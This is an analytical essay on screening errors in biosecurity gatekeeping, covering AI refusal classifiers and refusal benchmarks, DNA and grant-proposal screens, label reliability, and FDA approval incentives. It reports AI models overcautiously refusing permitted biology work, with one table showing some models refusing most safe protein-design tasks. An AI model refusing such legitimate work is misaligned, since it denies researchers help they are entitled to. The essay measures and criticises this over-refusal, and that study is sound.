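The 85% figure measures the fall in diversions, not how many dangerous requests now get through. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150. The fall would be 85% whether the dangerous request was among the 150 still diverted or the 850 that Fable 5 now answers. Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the rate at which the classifier wrongly approves dangerous requests. The announcement describes both a better classifier and a looser boundary, and without that rate nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from each. A developer has good reason not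 to publish exactly which requests its classifier misses, but an overall rate would help an attacker very little.

Biologists had objected well before the update. The fullest complaint is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist. It was written while Fable 5 was offline because of a US export-control order. The biologist argued that Anthropic had shown no evidence that access to current models makes mass killing easier than other technologies do, and that nearly all technology can be used for good or harm. The biologist also argued that progress in biology depends more on slow experiments than on intelligence, so a sudden leap in danger is unlikely and regulators can respond as problems appear. Finally, the biologist warned that governments might require filters as broad as Fable 5's on every new model.

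The objection that bears most directly on the classifier is about evidence. Anthropic justified its filter with tests of the model's biological abilities, but outsiders cannot see the questions, the answers or the grading. The biologist therefore examined a public Anthropic benchmark of bioinformatics skill, and reported several errors. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse. The biologist had not checked every problem and allowed that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. Errors in a skills benchmark say little about a danger classifier, but they do weaken the case for taking the hidden tests on trust. (Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, sponsored the post, which leans on essays by Mechanize's founders.)

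Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. This defense is reasonable as far as it goes, because programmers and writers got Fable 5 sooner and biologists would have been using an older model either way. But the company does not explain why it could not exempt coursework and lab results before the launch, alongside its other preparations. The defense also does not address virologists and drug developers, whose requests were still diverted after August.

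### When the text does not reveal the purpose

A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed threats only if dangerous and safe requests differ in a way it can detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases in which such a difference was doubtful. All five involved models weaker than Fable 5.

In one case, a researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments, but the collection also included starting points for molecules that paralyse. In another, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer, again mostly in a therapeutic context. Anthropic's classifier let nearly all of this through, which the company writes was "by design". The classifier was built to keep novices from learning how to make known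 weapons capable of catastrophe. It was not meant to cover new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons.

So the classifier made no mistake by its own rules. Whether this was a false approval depends on what the researchers meant to do with the results, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The same is true of a grant application that the classifier did not block, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant proposed to delete a gene and confirm that the virus became weaker, but knowing what the gene does would be equally useful to somebody who wanted to keep or strengthen its function.

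In another case, the classifier did block a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. But Anthropic's investigators were worried partly because a military institute would carry out the research, and a request for the same experiment could easily lack that information about the applicant.

Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use areas, a classifier alone cannot both allow beneficial uses and prevent harmful ones, and that developers also need to know who is asking. Verification programmes try to establish this. The same reasoning applies to any screen that uses only the text of a request, because identical requests get the same score whoever sends them.

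Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, so they do not show how common the problem is. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Measuring refusals in biology

Three research groups published tests of biological over-refusal between May and July 2026. These tests are the best comparison between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

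*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, giving each model every task five times. Each set contained a safe, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same task, which differed only in the target. For example, the task might be to design a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein in the safe version, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on the US list of regulated agents in the dual-use version.

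| Model | Safe tasks refused | Dual-use tasks refused | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 more tasks than Opus 4.6 with no benefit on this test, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use task. Of those 23 tasks, 21 involved ordinary human proteins. Refusals also depended on the kind of work. Across four Anthropic models, refusal rates for safe tasks ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for making a protein more stable. GPT-5.5 refused a slightly larger share of safe tasks than borderline ones (58% against 52%), so its refusals clearly depended on something other than the danger of the target.

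Refusing 100% of the dual-use tasks may be too cautious, however. A protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues labelled these tasks by looking up the target on regulatory lists, without judging what the finished protein would do. They also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, and the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused all of them every time. Grok may therefore have helped with some dual-use tasks because it correctly distinguished them from harmful requests, not because its safeguards have a gap.

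*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions instead of design tasks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. Some of the harmless prompts are about topics close to dangerous subjects but involve nothing hazardous. Of the 52 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous prompts, 96.4%, but also refused about 24% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were concentrated in the subjects nearest the boundary between dangerous and harmless. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many also answered most of the dangerous ones.

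In the most encouraging result, a repeat test found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts in July, up from 45.5% in May, while its answers to harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all the July refusals came from a filter outside the model, which Google had evidently added since May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, with almost no room for improvement on harmless prompts because it already answered nearly all of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation behind the test, concludes that answering dangerous prompts and refusing harmless ones do not trade off one for one. The Gemini result supports this conclusion and also shows that a published score can be out of date within weeks.

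Newer models have not closed the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports how a model called Beam did on the same 542 prompts. Beam handled 97.2% of the harmless prompts as expected, but refused only 62.9% of the prompts about catastrophic harm. It refused slightly more (67.3%) of the less dangerous prompts, which were about legitimate research that somebody could exploit.

Both of these tests put the danger in the words of the request. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) hid it in attached data. One task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, which can be identified as a toxin only by analysing the attached sequence. They tested 16 combinations of model and software on 46 such tasks and 61 routine ones adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for concealed hazards.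 Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work, which would give it a negative *J*.

Most of these refusals came from filters that companies run separately from the model. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%. A filter that reacts to wording can block a routine task about antivenom because it mentions a toxin, yet miss the concealed toxin because nothing in the wording signals it. The test is deliberately hard because its hazardous tasks leave out obvious warning words, so its catch rates do not show how filters perform on ordinary traffic. The test does show what a filter misses when it checks the wording of a request but not the underlying biology.

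Models that could reason about the data did a little better. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, the models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. This estimate is based on a small sample because the filters blocked so many requests before any reasoning began.

### Preprints, DNA orders and grant proposals

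Other screens check documents or DNA sequences, which leaves more time for each decision. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened about 52,000 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They used a word filter and a language model that scored titles and abstracts against 17 categories, including nine for kinds of dual-use research and three for pathogens of pandemic potential. They routinely found material close to dual-use research, and it often exceeded the risk thresholds even in studies with legitimate public health aims.

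This finding concerns the papers' subject matter. Sharma and colleagues say that their scores do not measure whether anyone could use a paper to cause harm, and an abstract seldom contains enough detail to tell. A server that held back every paper above the threshold would block much public health research. The scores could still help an editor choose which papers to read in full.

DNA screening has a more concrete target. Software compares each ordered sequence with a database of known dangerous ones and flags the order if the closest match is dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this method flags some harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism, and misses hazards that resemble nothing in the database.

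AI makes the second problem worse, since protein-design tools can propose new versions of a dangerous protein with unfamiliar sequences. A 2025 study in Science by Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found that such redesigned proteins could escape screening and that software updates reduced the problem. Their follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), tested whether four updated tools would still recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. The test set had 5,505 sequences related to dangerous proteins and 1,036 related to harmless ones.

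Two of the tools worked well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), the length US guidance recommended that screening tools handle by October 2026. A third missed more threats as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences, so a DNA company's choice of software affects which errors it makes. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better, but the four tools' scores on 50-nucleotide pieces still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous sequences and equal error rates for both, those scores would mean classifying 75% and 90% of the sequences correctly.

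The results are reassuring about the updates, with two reservations. Wittmann and colleagues included a redesigned protein only if at least three of the four tools had flagged its full sequence in the earlier study, which excluded the hardest cases. And "dangerous" here means that software predicted the redesigned protein would probably keep its structure; nobody made the proteins to check. A separate laboratory study with harmless stand-ins suggests that it is difficult, with current design tools, to produce proteins that both work and look unfamiliar enough to get past the updated software. Several of the researchers work for companies that make DNA or screening tools, which gave them access to the software and an interest in the result.

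*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare comparison of a simple screen and a language model on real proposals, using 959 applications to a national programme in India. The screens checked relevance to the funding call, not danger, but their errors have the same structure as those of a danger screen. A committee had sent 323 of the proposals to expert review and rejected the other 636.

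| | Keyword rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligible proposals wrongly rejected** | 68 of 323 | 175 of 323 |
| **Ineligible proposals wrongly kept** | 115 of 636 | 96 of 636 |
| **Youden's *J*** | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The language model rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. Its cut-off was a little stricter than that of the keyword rules, but this explains only a small part of the difference, because it kept nearly as many ineligible proposals as they did. Specialists had written the keyword lists for this call, while the language model worked from a single structured prompt, with extra rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. A better prompt or a stronger model might well reverse the result. The keyword rules also had the advantage that an applicant or auditor could trace each rejection to the words that caused it.

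Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that a first screen should above all avoid rejecting good proposals, because reviewers can remove weak ones later but never see those already excluded. A screen for dangerous research cannot adopt this rule unchanged, because wrongly approving a dangerous project may be impossible to correct. It can follow the same reasoning if it sends flagged work to a reviewer instead of rejecting it automatically.

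### How reliable are the labels?

Every accuracy figure so far compares a screen's decision with a label that people assigned. In the Indian study, the label was the committee's decision, and committees change their minds. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses AI to pick out weak grant applications and has people recheck each one before removing it. In the foundation's 2020 competition, the average project moved 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the final panels. Some of that movement came from what panels learned in interviews, but the rest suggests that different experts would have produced different "correct" answers for the AI to match.

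Danger is harder to label than merit because almost none of the feared outcomes happen, so experts have little to check their judgment against. Figures on how often independent experts agree about danger are hard to find. In 2025, NIH staff considered certain tuberculosis studies safe, but the leadership read the same definition differently and suspended them. Marshall and colleagues dealt with the labeling problem by putting every prompt through three rounds of review and keeping only those on which the experts reached consensus. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the disputed cases, which a working gatekeeper still has to decide. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a refusal test in biology has no single correct answer, since how much risk to accept depends on values and on who is using the system.

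GPT-5.5 shows how much the definition matters.

| Test | What makes a request "safe" | Safe requests GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Weidener and colleagues** | The target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag | 58% |
| **Wintermute and colleagues** | The task comes from published research | about 44% |
| **Marshall and colleagues** | Experts agreed that anyone should get an answer | about 2% or less |

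The tests differed in their tasks as well as their labels. The first two used laboratory design and analysis tasks, while the third used questions. Even so, a company could accurately quote the last figure and a frustrated biologist the first. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 92% of the safe tasks in the first test, but in the third it answered nearly all the harmless prompts and more than 70% of the dangerous ones. Differences in how each group accessed the model or graded its replies probably explain part of that gap.

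Wrong labels also limit what any test can show. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect screen will score only 95%, and a screen that scores 95% might really be right anywhere from 90% to 100% of the time. The effect is much larger when dangerous proposals are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous. If experts recognise all 10 but also label 1% of the safe ones as dangerous, they will label about 110 proposals as dangerous in total. A perfect screen would flag only the 10 that really are, so it would appear to catch only 9% of the dangerous proposals. The same test would give a perfect score to a screen that copied the experts exactly, although about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

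A developer can reduce this problem by having several experts label each test case independently, then reporting the screen's results separately for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they disagreed. The error rate is meaningful for cases where they agreed, but for the others it is more useful to measure how often the screen refers the case to a person.

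## Why FDA reviewers are thought to lean toward rejection

Experts who judge danger accurately may still reject too much if they are blamed only for approving something harmful. Critics have argued for half a century that FDA reviewers are in this position. When an approved drug kills people, reporters can interview the families and name the officials who approved it. When the agency holds back a drug that would have saved people, those people die of the disease they already had, and their doctors may never learn that a treatment existed. Alex Tabarrok, the economist who wrote FEE's commentary on the FDA, says these victims lie in an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that reviewers are immune from negligence lawsuits, so they fear public humiliation instead.

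The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, so that *A* = 9 and *R* = 1. The gatekeeper should then approve anything with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. If the reviewer feels only a tenth of *R*, that cut-off falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1%. For a drug with a 5% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.45 from approval and 0.95 from rejection, so the public is better off with approval. But the reviewer feels the loss from rejection as only 0.095, which is less than 0.45, and rejects the drug.

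For the same reason, delay looks less harmful to a reviewer than it is. With these losses and a perfect review that adds a loss of 0.1, a gatekeeper should start asking for more review when the risk reaches 1 in 90. If that added loss comes entirely from patients waiting, and the reviewer feels a tenth of it, the reviewer starts asking at 1 in 900.

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, says his team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months in the early 1980s, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By his account, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin about five months after the application, so the story is better evidence of the motive for caution than of the harm it causes.

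### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The FDA's most famous success was delaying thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up the American application because the company had not tested the drug well enough, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it. Some Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the law put few limits on experimental use. The political scientist David Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets, and women who took them in early pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

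Senator Estes Kefauver's bill, which grew out of a campaign against high drug prices, seemed likely to fail until the thalidomide story broke, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*. The resulting 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. After 1962, the company had to wait for approval however long it took, so a reviewer's hesitation kept a drug off the market instead of letting it through by default.

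Applications also became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, quotes a commentary on Kelsey's medal which argued that other officials learned they would get no credit for saving lives by approving drugs quickly.

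### What Peltzman measured

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether the 1962 amendments had helped consumers. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how much of the fall the amendments caused, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

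Peltzman also tested whether the missing drugs might have been worthless. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors gained experience with it. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money. He estimated that the amendments saved roughly $100 million a year but lost $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

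FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt disputed the first step in a statement printed in the US Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), arguing that the decline in new drugs had begun in the late 1950s and was worldwide. He added that it was far greater among drugs offering little or no therapeutic gain, while modest and important advances had arrived at a roughly constant rate since the mid-1950s. Peltzman's equation already allowed for the earlier decline, and in reply to an earlier version of the FDA's argument, he said the agency's ratings of importance were subjective. A worldwide decline also doesn't explain why the US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

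The second step is weaker. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected at a 1973 hearing that doctors' purchases are poor evidence of a drug's merit, since doctors often prescribe badly. If doctors don't learn from experience, steady demand doesn't show that a drug works. An economist on the staff of a government review panel later concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm judgment on whether the amendments had helped or hurt consumers overall.

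Peltzman's result also concerns the effects of a law rather than reviewers' fears. Even a reviewer with no fear of blame would have had to require controlled trials, and the cost of those trials could have stopped many drugs before any reviewer saw them. The article also left out safety. In a longer study, Peltzman judged that the amendments had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor delayed any extraordinary advance, though he thought the new procedures went too far in avoiding risk.

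### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971, examined the medical evidence on most of them, and surveyed doctors in both countries. He found that the US had fallen well behind, and that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost through side effects. This delay became known as the "drug lag". Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found several long delays among 14 important drugs. One was propranolol, a treatment for high blood pressure that reached British patients more than seven years before American ones. The GAO held both the FDA and the companies responsible for the delays. However, some of the 14 drugs had reached Americans before patients in some other countries.

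In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this claim was nearly circular, because a drug was "known" to be safe and effective only once the FDA judged the evidence good enough to approve it. By 1974 the director of the FDA's drugs bureau had withdrawn the claim and accepted that some drugs sold abroad offered modest gains.

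The clearest case of overcaution from this period may have had little to do with blame. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block them, and that this official distrusted everything companies said and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The official might have held these views just as firmly if nobody in Congress had been watching. Caution also had benefits that were hard to see at the time. Practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that critics wanted from Britain, turned out to have further side effects once British doctors were using them.

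The best-known evidence for the blame argument is Schmidt's 1974 testimony. Schmidt said that the FDA could not find one instance in its history of a congressional hearing into its failure to approve a new drug, and that hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Schmidt also promised in a written statement that in difficult cases the FDA would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety".

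Schmidt was a commissioner under attack, so he had an interest in persuading senators to criticise approvals less. Reviewers also faced pressure to approve drugs. Seidman notes that congressional interest probably helped the Parkinson's drug L-dopa win approval. At the same 1974 hearings, eleven current and former FDA employees complained that their superiors supported them when they recommended approval and harassed them when they raised doubts. A government inquiry reported in 1977 that senior officials had indeed moved reviewers who were adversarial toward companies. It concluded that the officials did so because they believed approval should be easier, and that industry did not dominate the agency.

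Congress has since heard complaints about refusals as well. *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues* (Brennan, 2016) describes a 2016 Senate hearing at which the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease, called on the FDA to approve a drug for it.

### Reputation before several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains the FDA's incentives differently. In his theory, the agency protects its reputation with audiences that want different things. Legislators and reporters may attack a dangerous approval, while patients' groups, investors and financial analysts complain about a slow one. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that the main consequence of missing a review deadline is criticism, not a loss of money.

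In the earlier example, organised patients make the reviewer feel more of *R*. If the reviewer feels all of it, the cut-off returns to 10%. If a campaign makes a false rejection feel twice as bad as it really is, the cut-off rises to about 18%, and the reviewer approves some drugs that the public would be better off without.

Carpenter tested the theory in 2002 by comparing review times for different diseases, controlling for many clinical factors. The FDA reviewed drugs faster when the richest organisation representing the disease had more money and when the disease got more media coverage. The number of patients' groups also mattered, though not in a simple way. Changes in the party or ideology of Congress and the president made no apparent difference. On this evidence, people with an obscure disease and no wealthy charity wait longest. A general fear of approving bad drugs would not explain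 that pattern.

Speed also varies within the agency. A report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that in the years up to 2012 the cancer and antiviral divisions approved new drugs about twice as fast as the average division, with no loss of safety. The theory would predict this, because cancer and HIV patients are unusually well organised. But their diseases are also deadly, and Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations suggest that a gatekeeper trying only to minimise harm should be less strict about such drugs. The faster approvals could therefore reflect either political pressure or good judgment. The same is true of the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020, which had unprecedented net benefits according to *Peltzman Revisited*, because the harm from delay was both obvious to the public and very large.

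Pressure to decide quickly can cause false approvals. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing drugs and introduced industry fees to pay for more staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved at the last moment later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts than others. Data on advisory committee meetings suggested that officials had run short of time to settle the labelling and plan how to manage risks. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be riskier, which would produce the same pattern. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs to reduce this problem, but an observational study cannot rule out this explanation.

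### Errors in both directions

In several comparisons, the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than its counterparts abroad, which would be surprising if its reviewers were uniformly reluctant to approve them. The FDA reported to Congress that the GAO had found it faster than Britain's regulator by 1994. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* summarises a 2012 study by Downing and colleagues, which compared the FDA with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. In that study, the FDA had the shortest total review time and was the first to approve most drugs, on average about three months ahead of the EMA. For cancer drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* reports a median review time of 200 days at the FDA and 426 in Europe.

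Not all of that gap reflects greater willingness to approve. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* reports median total approval times of 244 days at the FDA and 428 at the EMA for drugs approved from 2019 to 2021. The agencies' own scientific assessments took 184 and 218 days respectively. Much of the remaining European time went on companies' replies to questions and the European Commission's formal decision.

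Review times also don't measure caution that comes earlier, when an agency tells a company how large a trial it must run. Companies seldom apply with a drug they expect to fail, so few applications end in rejection. *New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) found that Health Canada approved 257 of the 272 new substances it considered between December 2015 and December 2022. Being faster than Europe does not prove that the FDA is fast enough, since European regulators may fear blame too.

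Safety problems after approval are common. Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 that 71 of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (32%) were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or safety communication. Only three were withdrawn. Most of the other approvals may well have been correct, because a drug with a newly discovered risk can still do more good than harm.

Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, was a more serious failure. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased heart attacks and strokes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* reports that an FDA medical officer then told the Senate that colleagues had discounted the recommendations of the agency's own safety researchers. We would expect an agency that always leaned toward rejection to act quickly on such warnings.

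Later events fit the blame argument better. The FDA's "approvable" letters withheld approval until a company did more work. According to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, a researcher counted 35 of them from 2001 to 2004, with an average delay of 20 months. The FDA sent another 36 between January 2006 and October 2007, more than twice the earlier annual rate. The agency may have raised its safety standards after Vioxx, or it may have been waiting for the political controversy to subside.

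The FDA has also approved drugs on thin evidence. Under accelerated approval, it can accept an indirect measure of benefit if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients do better. It approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm this way in 2021. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope* says the agency did so despite questionable data on effectiveness and opposition from some of its own units, and that a congressional investigation followed. Biogen, the manufacturer, abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so it is still not known whether the approval was right.

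The FDA can err towards either approval or rejection under the same leaders. In February 2026 the commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would by default require one adequate trial instead of the usual two. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) criticised the change in a column. In July, after Makary had left, a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives (2026) attacked the FDA for reversing its position on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanding a new trial that advocates and scientists considered unethical.

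This record does not show that FDA reviewers lean uniformly toward rejection. Some parts of the agency leaned strongly that way around 1970, and reviewers still have reason to be cautious when nobody is campaigning for a drug. When patients are organised or a deadline is close, the pressure can favour approval. Carpenter's theory explains this mixture better than the simpler blame argument, but neither shows which kind of error now does more harm overall.

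### Where the comparison with research screening fails

Drug applicants rarely intend harm. They may exaggerate a drug's benefits, but its side effects still show up in trial data. A would-be attacker, however, can disguise a research plan or a request to a chatbot.

Bad drugs can also come off the market. The FDA's 1976 approval of a swine flu vaccine is a standard example of a false approval, with 532 cases of paralysis and 32 deaths. Those losses could not grow once vaccination stopped, but nobody can recall a published method or an escaped virus. A rejection rate that would be overcautious for painkillers could therefore be right for the most dangerous pathogen research.

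In research screening, the difference in who is visible may be reversed. Rejected scientists know who turned them down and can say so in public, as biologists did when Claude Fable 5 blocked their questions, while a false approval may have no victims for decades. Seidman observes that the bias toward identifiable victims can lead to too little protection as well as too much, since people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on mine safety. Before an engineered pandemic, the people it would kill are as anonymous as future mining casualties. A research gatekeeper might therefore lean toward approval in quiet years and toward rejection after a scare. American oversight of pathogen research has looked something like this. A federal panel allowed almost everything it reviewed, and a broad suspension followed in 2025.

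### Whether an AI screen inherits the lean

The people who choose a classifier's cut-off and label its training data may fear blame, as FDA reviewers are thought to. If somebody planned an attack with a chatbot's help, the chatbot's developer could expect headlines and lawsuits, but a patient who cannot get a blood test explained is unlikely to make the news. Fear of blame would explain Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, but so would an honest belief that *A* is very large. Refusal rates cannot show which explanation is right.

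AI developers face some pressure against overcaution that the FDA does not. A drug company that wants to sell in America has to deal with the FDA, whereas a frustrated user can switch to another chatbot. Anthropic loosened its classifier within about two months of the launch. Developers also differ widely in what they refuse, as the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues showed, so any fear of blame they share has not led them to the same threshold. But the pressure from customers comes from people using the product today, not from patients who would benefit from the research in ten years.

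Caution in the labels is harder to correct than caution in the cut-off. Take 1,000 requests that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous. With *A* = 9 and *R* = 1, the system should answer them all. Suppose the labellers expect criticism for missed dangers but not for false alarms, so they mark as dangerous anything with a risk above 1%. They will mark all 1,000 requests, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to score similar requests close to 100%, even though about 95% of them are harmless. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 10% will not help, because the scores will still be far above it. This can also happen when a language model writes the labels from overly cautious instructions.

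A developer can avoid this by asking labellers how likely each request is to be dangerous, instead of whether to block it. The classifier would then learn to score those requests at about 5%, and the developer could set and change the blocking threshold without retraining the model.

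## Measuring the cost of rejection and delay

The calculations so far have mostly set *R*, the loss from a false rejection, to a convenient number such as 1. A realistic value requires estimating what people lose when research is delayed or never happens. The usual method is to multiply the yearly benefit of a successful project by its chance of success and the length of the delay in years.

If a project has a 5% chance of producing a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year, its expected benefit is 50 lives saved a year. If a review delays all of that benefit by six months, the expected result is 25 fewer lives saved. No specific 25 people can be identified, because the figure is an average over a 95% chance that the delay causes no deaths and a 5% chance that it causes 500.

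Refusing a project has much the same effect as delaying it until somebody else does the same work. If another team would finish it four years later, the refusal leads to an expected 200 additional deaths. If nobody else would ever do it, the additional deaths continue until a better treatment would have made the project's treatment obsolete.

The same figures can be used to calculate how much danger would justify the wait. Suppose the project might also start an outbreak that kills a million people, and a six-month review would be certain to reveal whether it would. On average, the review then saves more lives than are lost to the delay if the chance of an outbreak is above 1 in 40,000. This threshold is the lower limit for referral, *c*/*A*, with both losses counted in lives.

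### Ethics review of medical trials

In the United States, most trials on people need approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects participants. In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate how many people die because these boards slow research down. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, a critical article in the Medical Journal of Australia, calls theirs the most sophisticated version of the argument.

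Whitney and Schneider started from a rough Australian estimate. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months. If all progress arrived two months late, about 60 more people would die each year. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that some of the improvement had nothing to do with research, and that some came from research in other countries, which Australian committees could not delay.

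The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on 17,200 heart attack patients between 1985 and 1987. Britain recruited 6,000 of them and the United States only 400. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. The trial's investigators blamed the American rules for the difference. If the US had recruited as many patients a month as Britain, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.

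Whitney and Schneider estimated the deaths caused by the eight-month delay by multiplying its length by three other numbers. About 19,600 Americans a month were eligible for the treatment. It cut their risk of death by 5.6 percentage points. The share of eligible patients who received clot-dissolving drugs rose by about 75 percentage points in the decade after the trial. The product is about 6,600 American deaths.

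The low end of each range they considered gives about 3,600 deaths, and the high end about 20,500. Most of that spread comes from the length of the delay, which was six months in the investigators' cautious estimate but 20 months if the US should have matched Britain's recruitment per head. Whitney and Schneider concede that they cannot prove how much the consent rules slowed the trial, and American cardiologists may have had other reasons for enrolling so few patients. The calculation also assumes that ISIS-2 caused the whole rise in use. A large Italian trial, GISSI, had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase reduced deaths, so some American doctors would probably have adopted it anyway.

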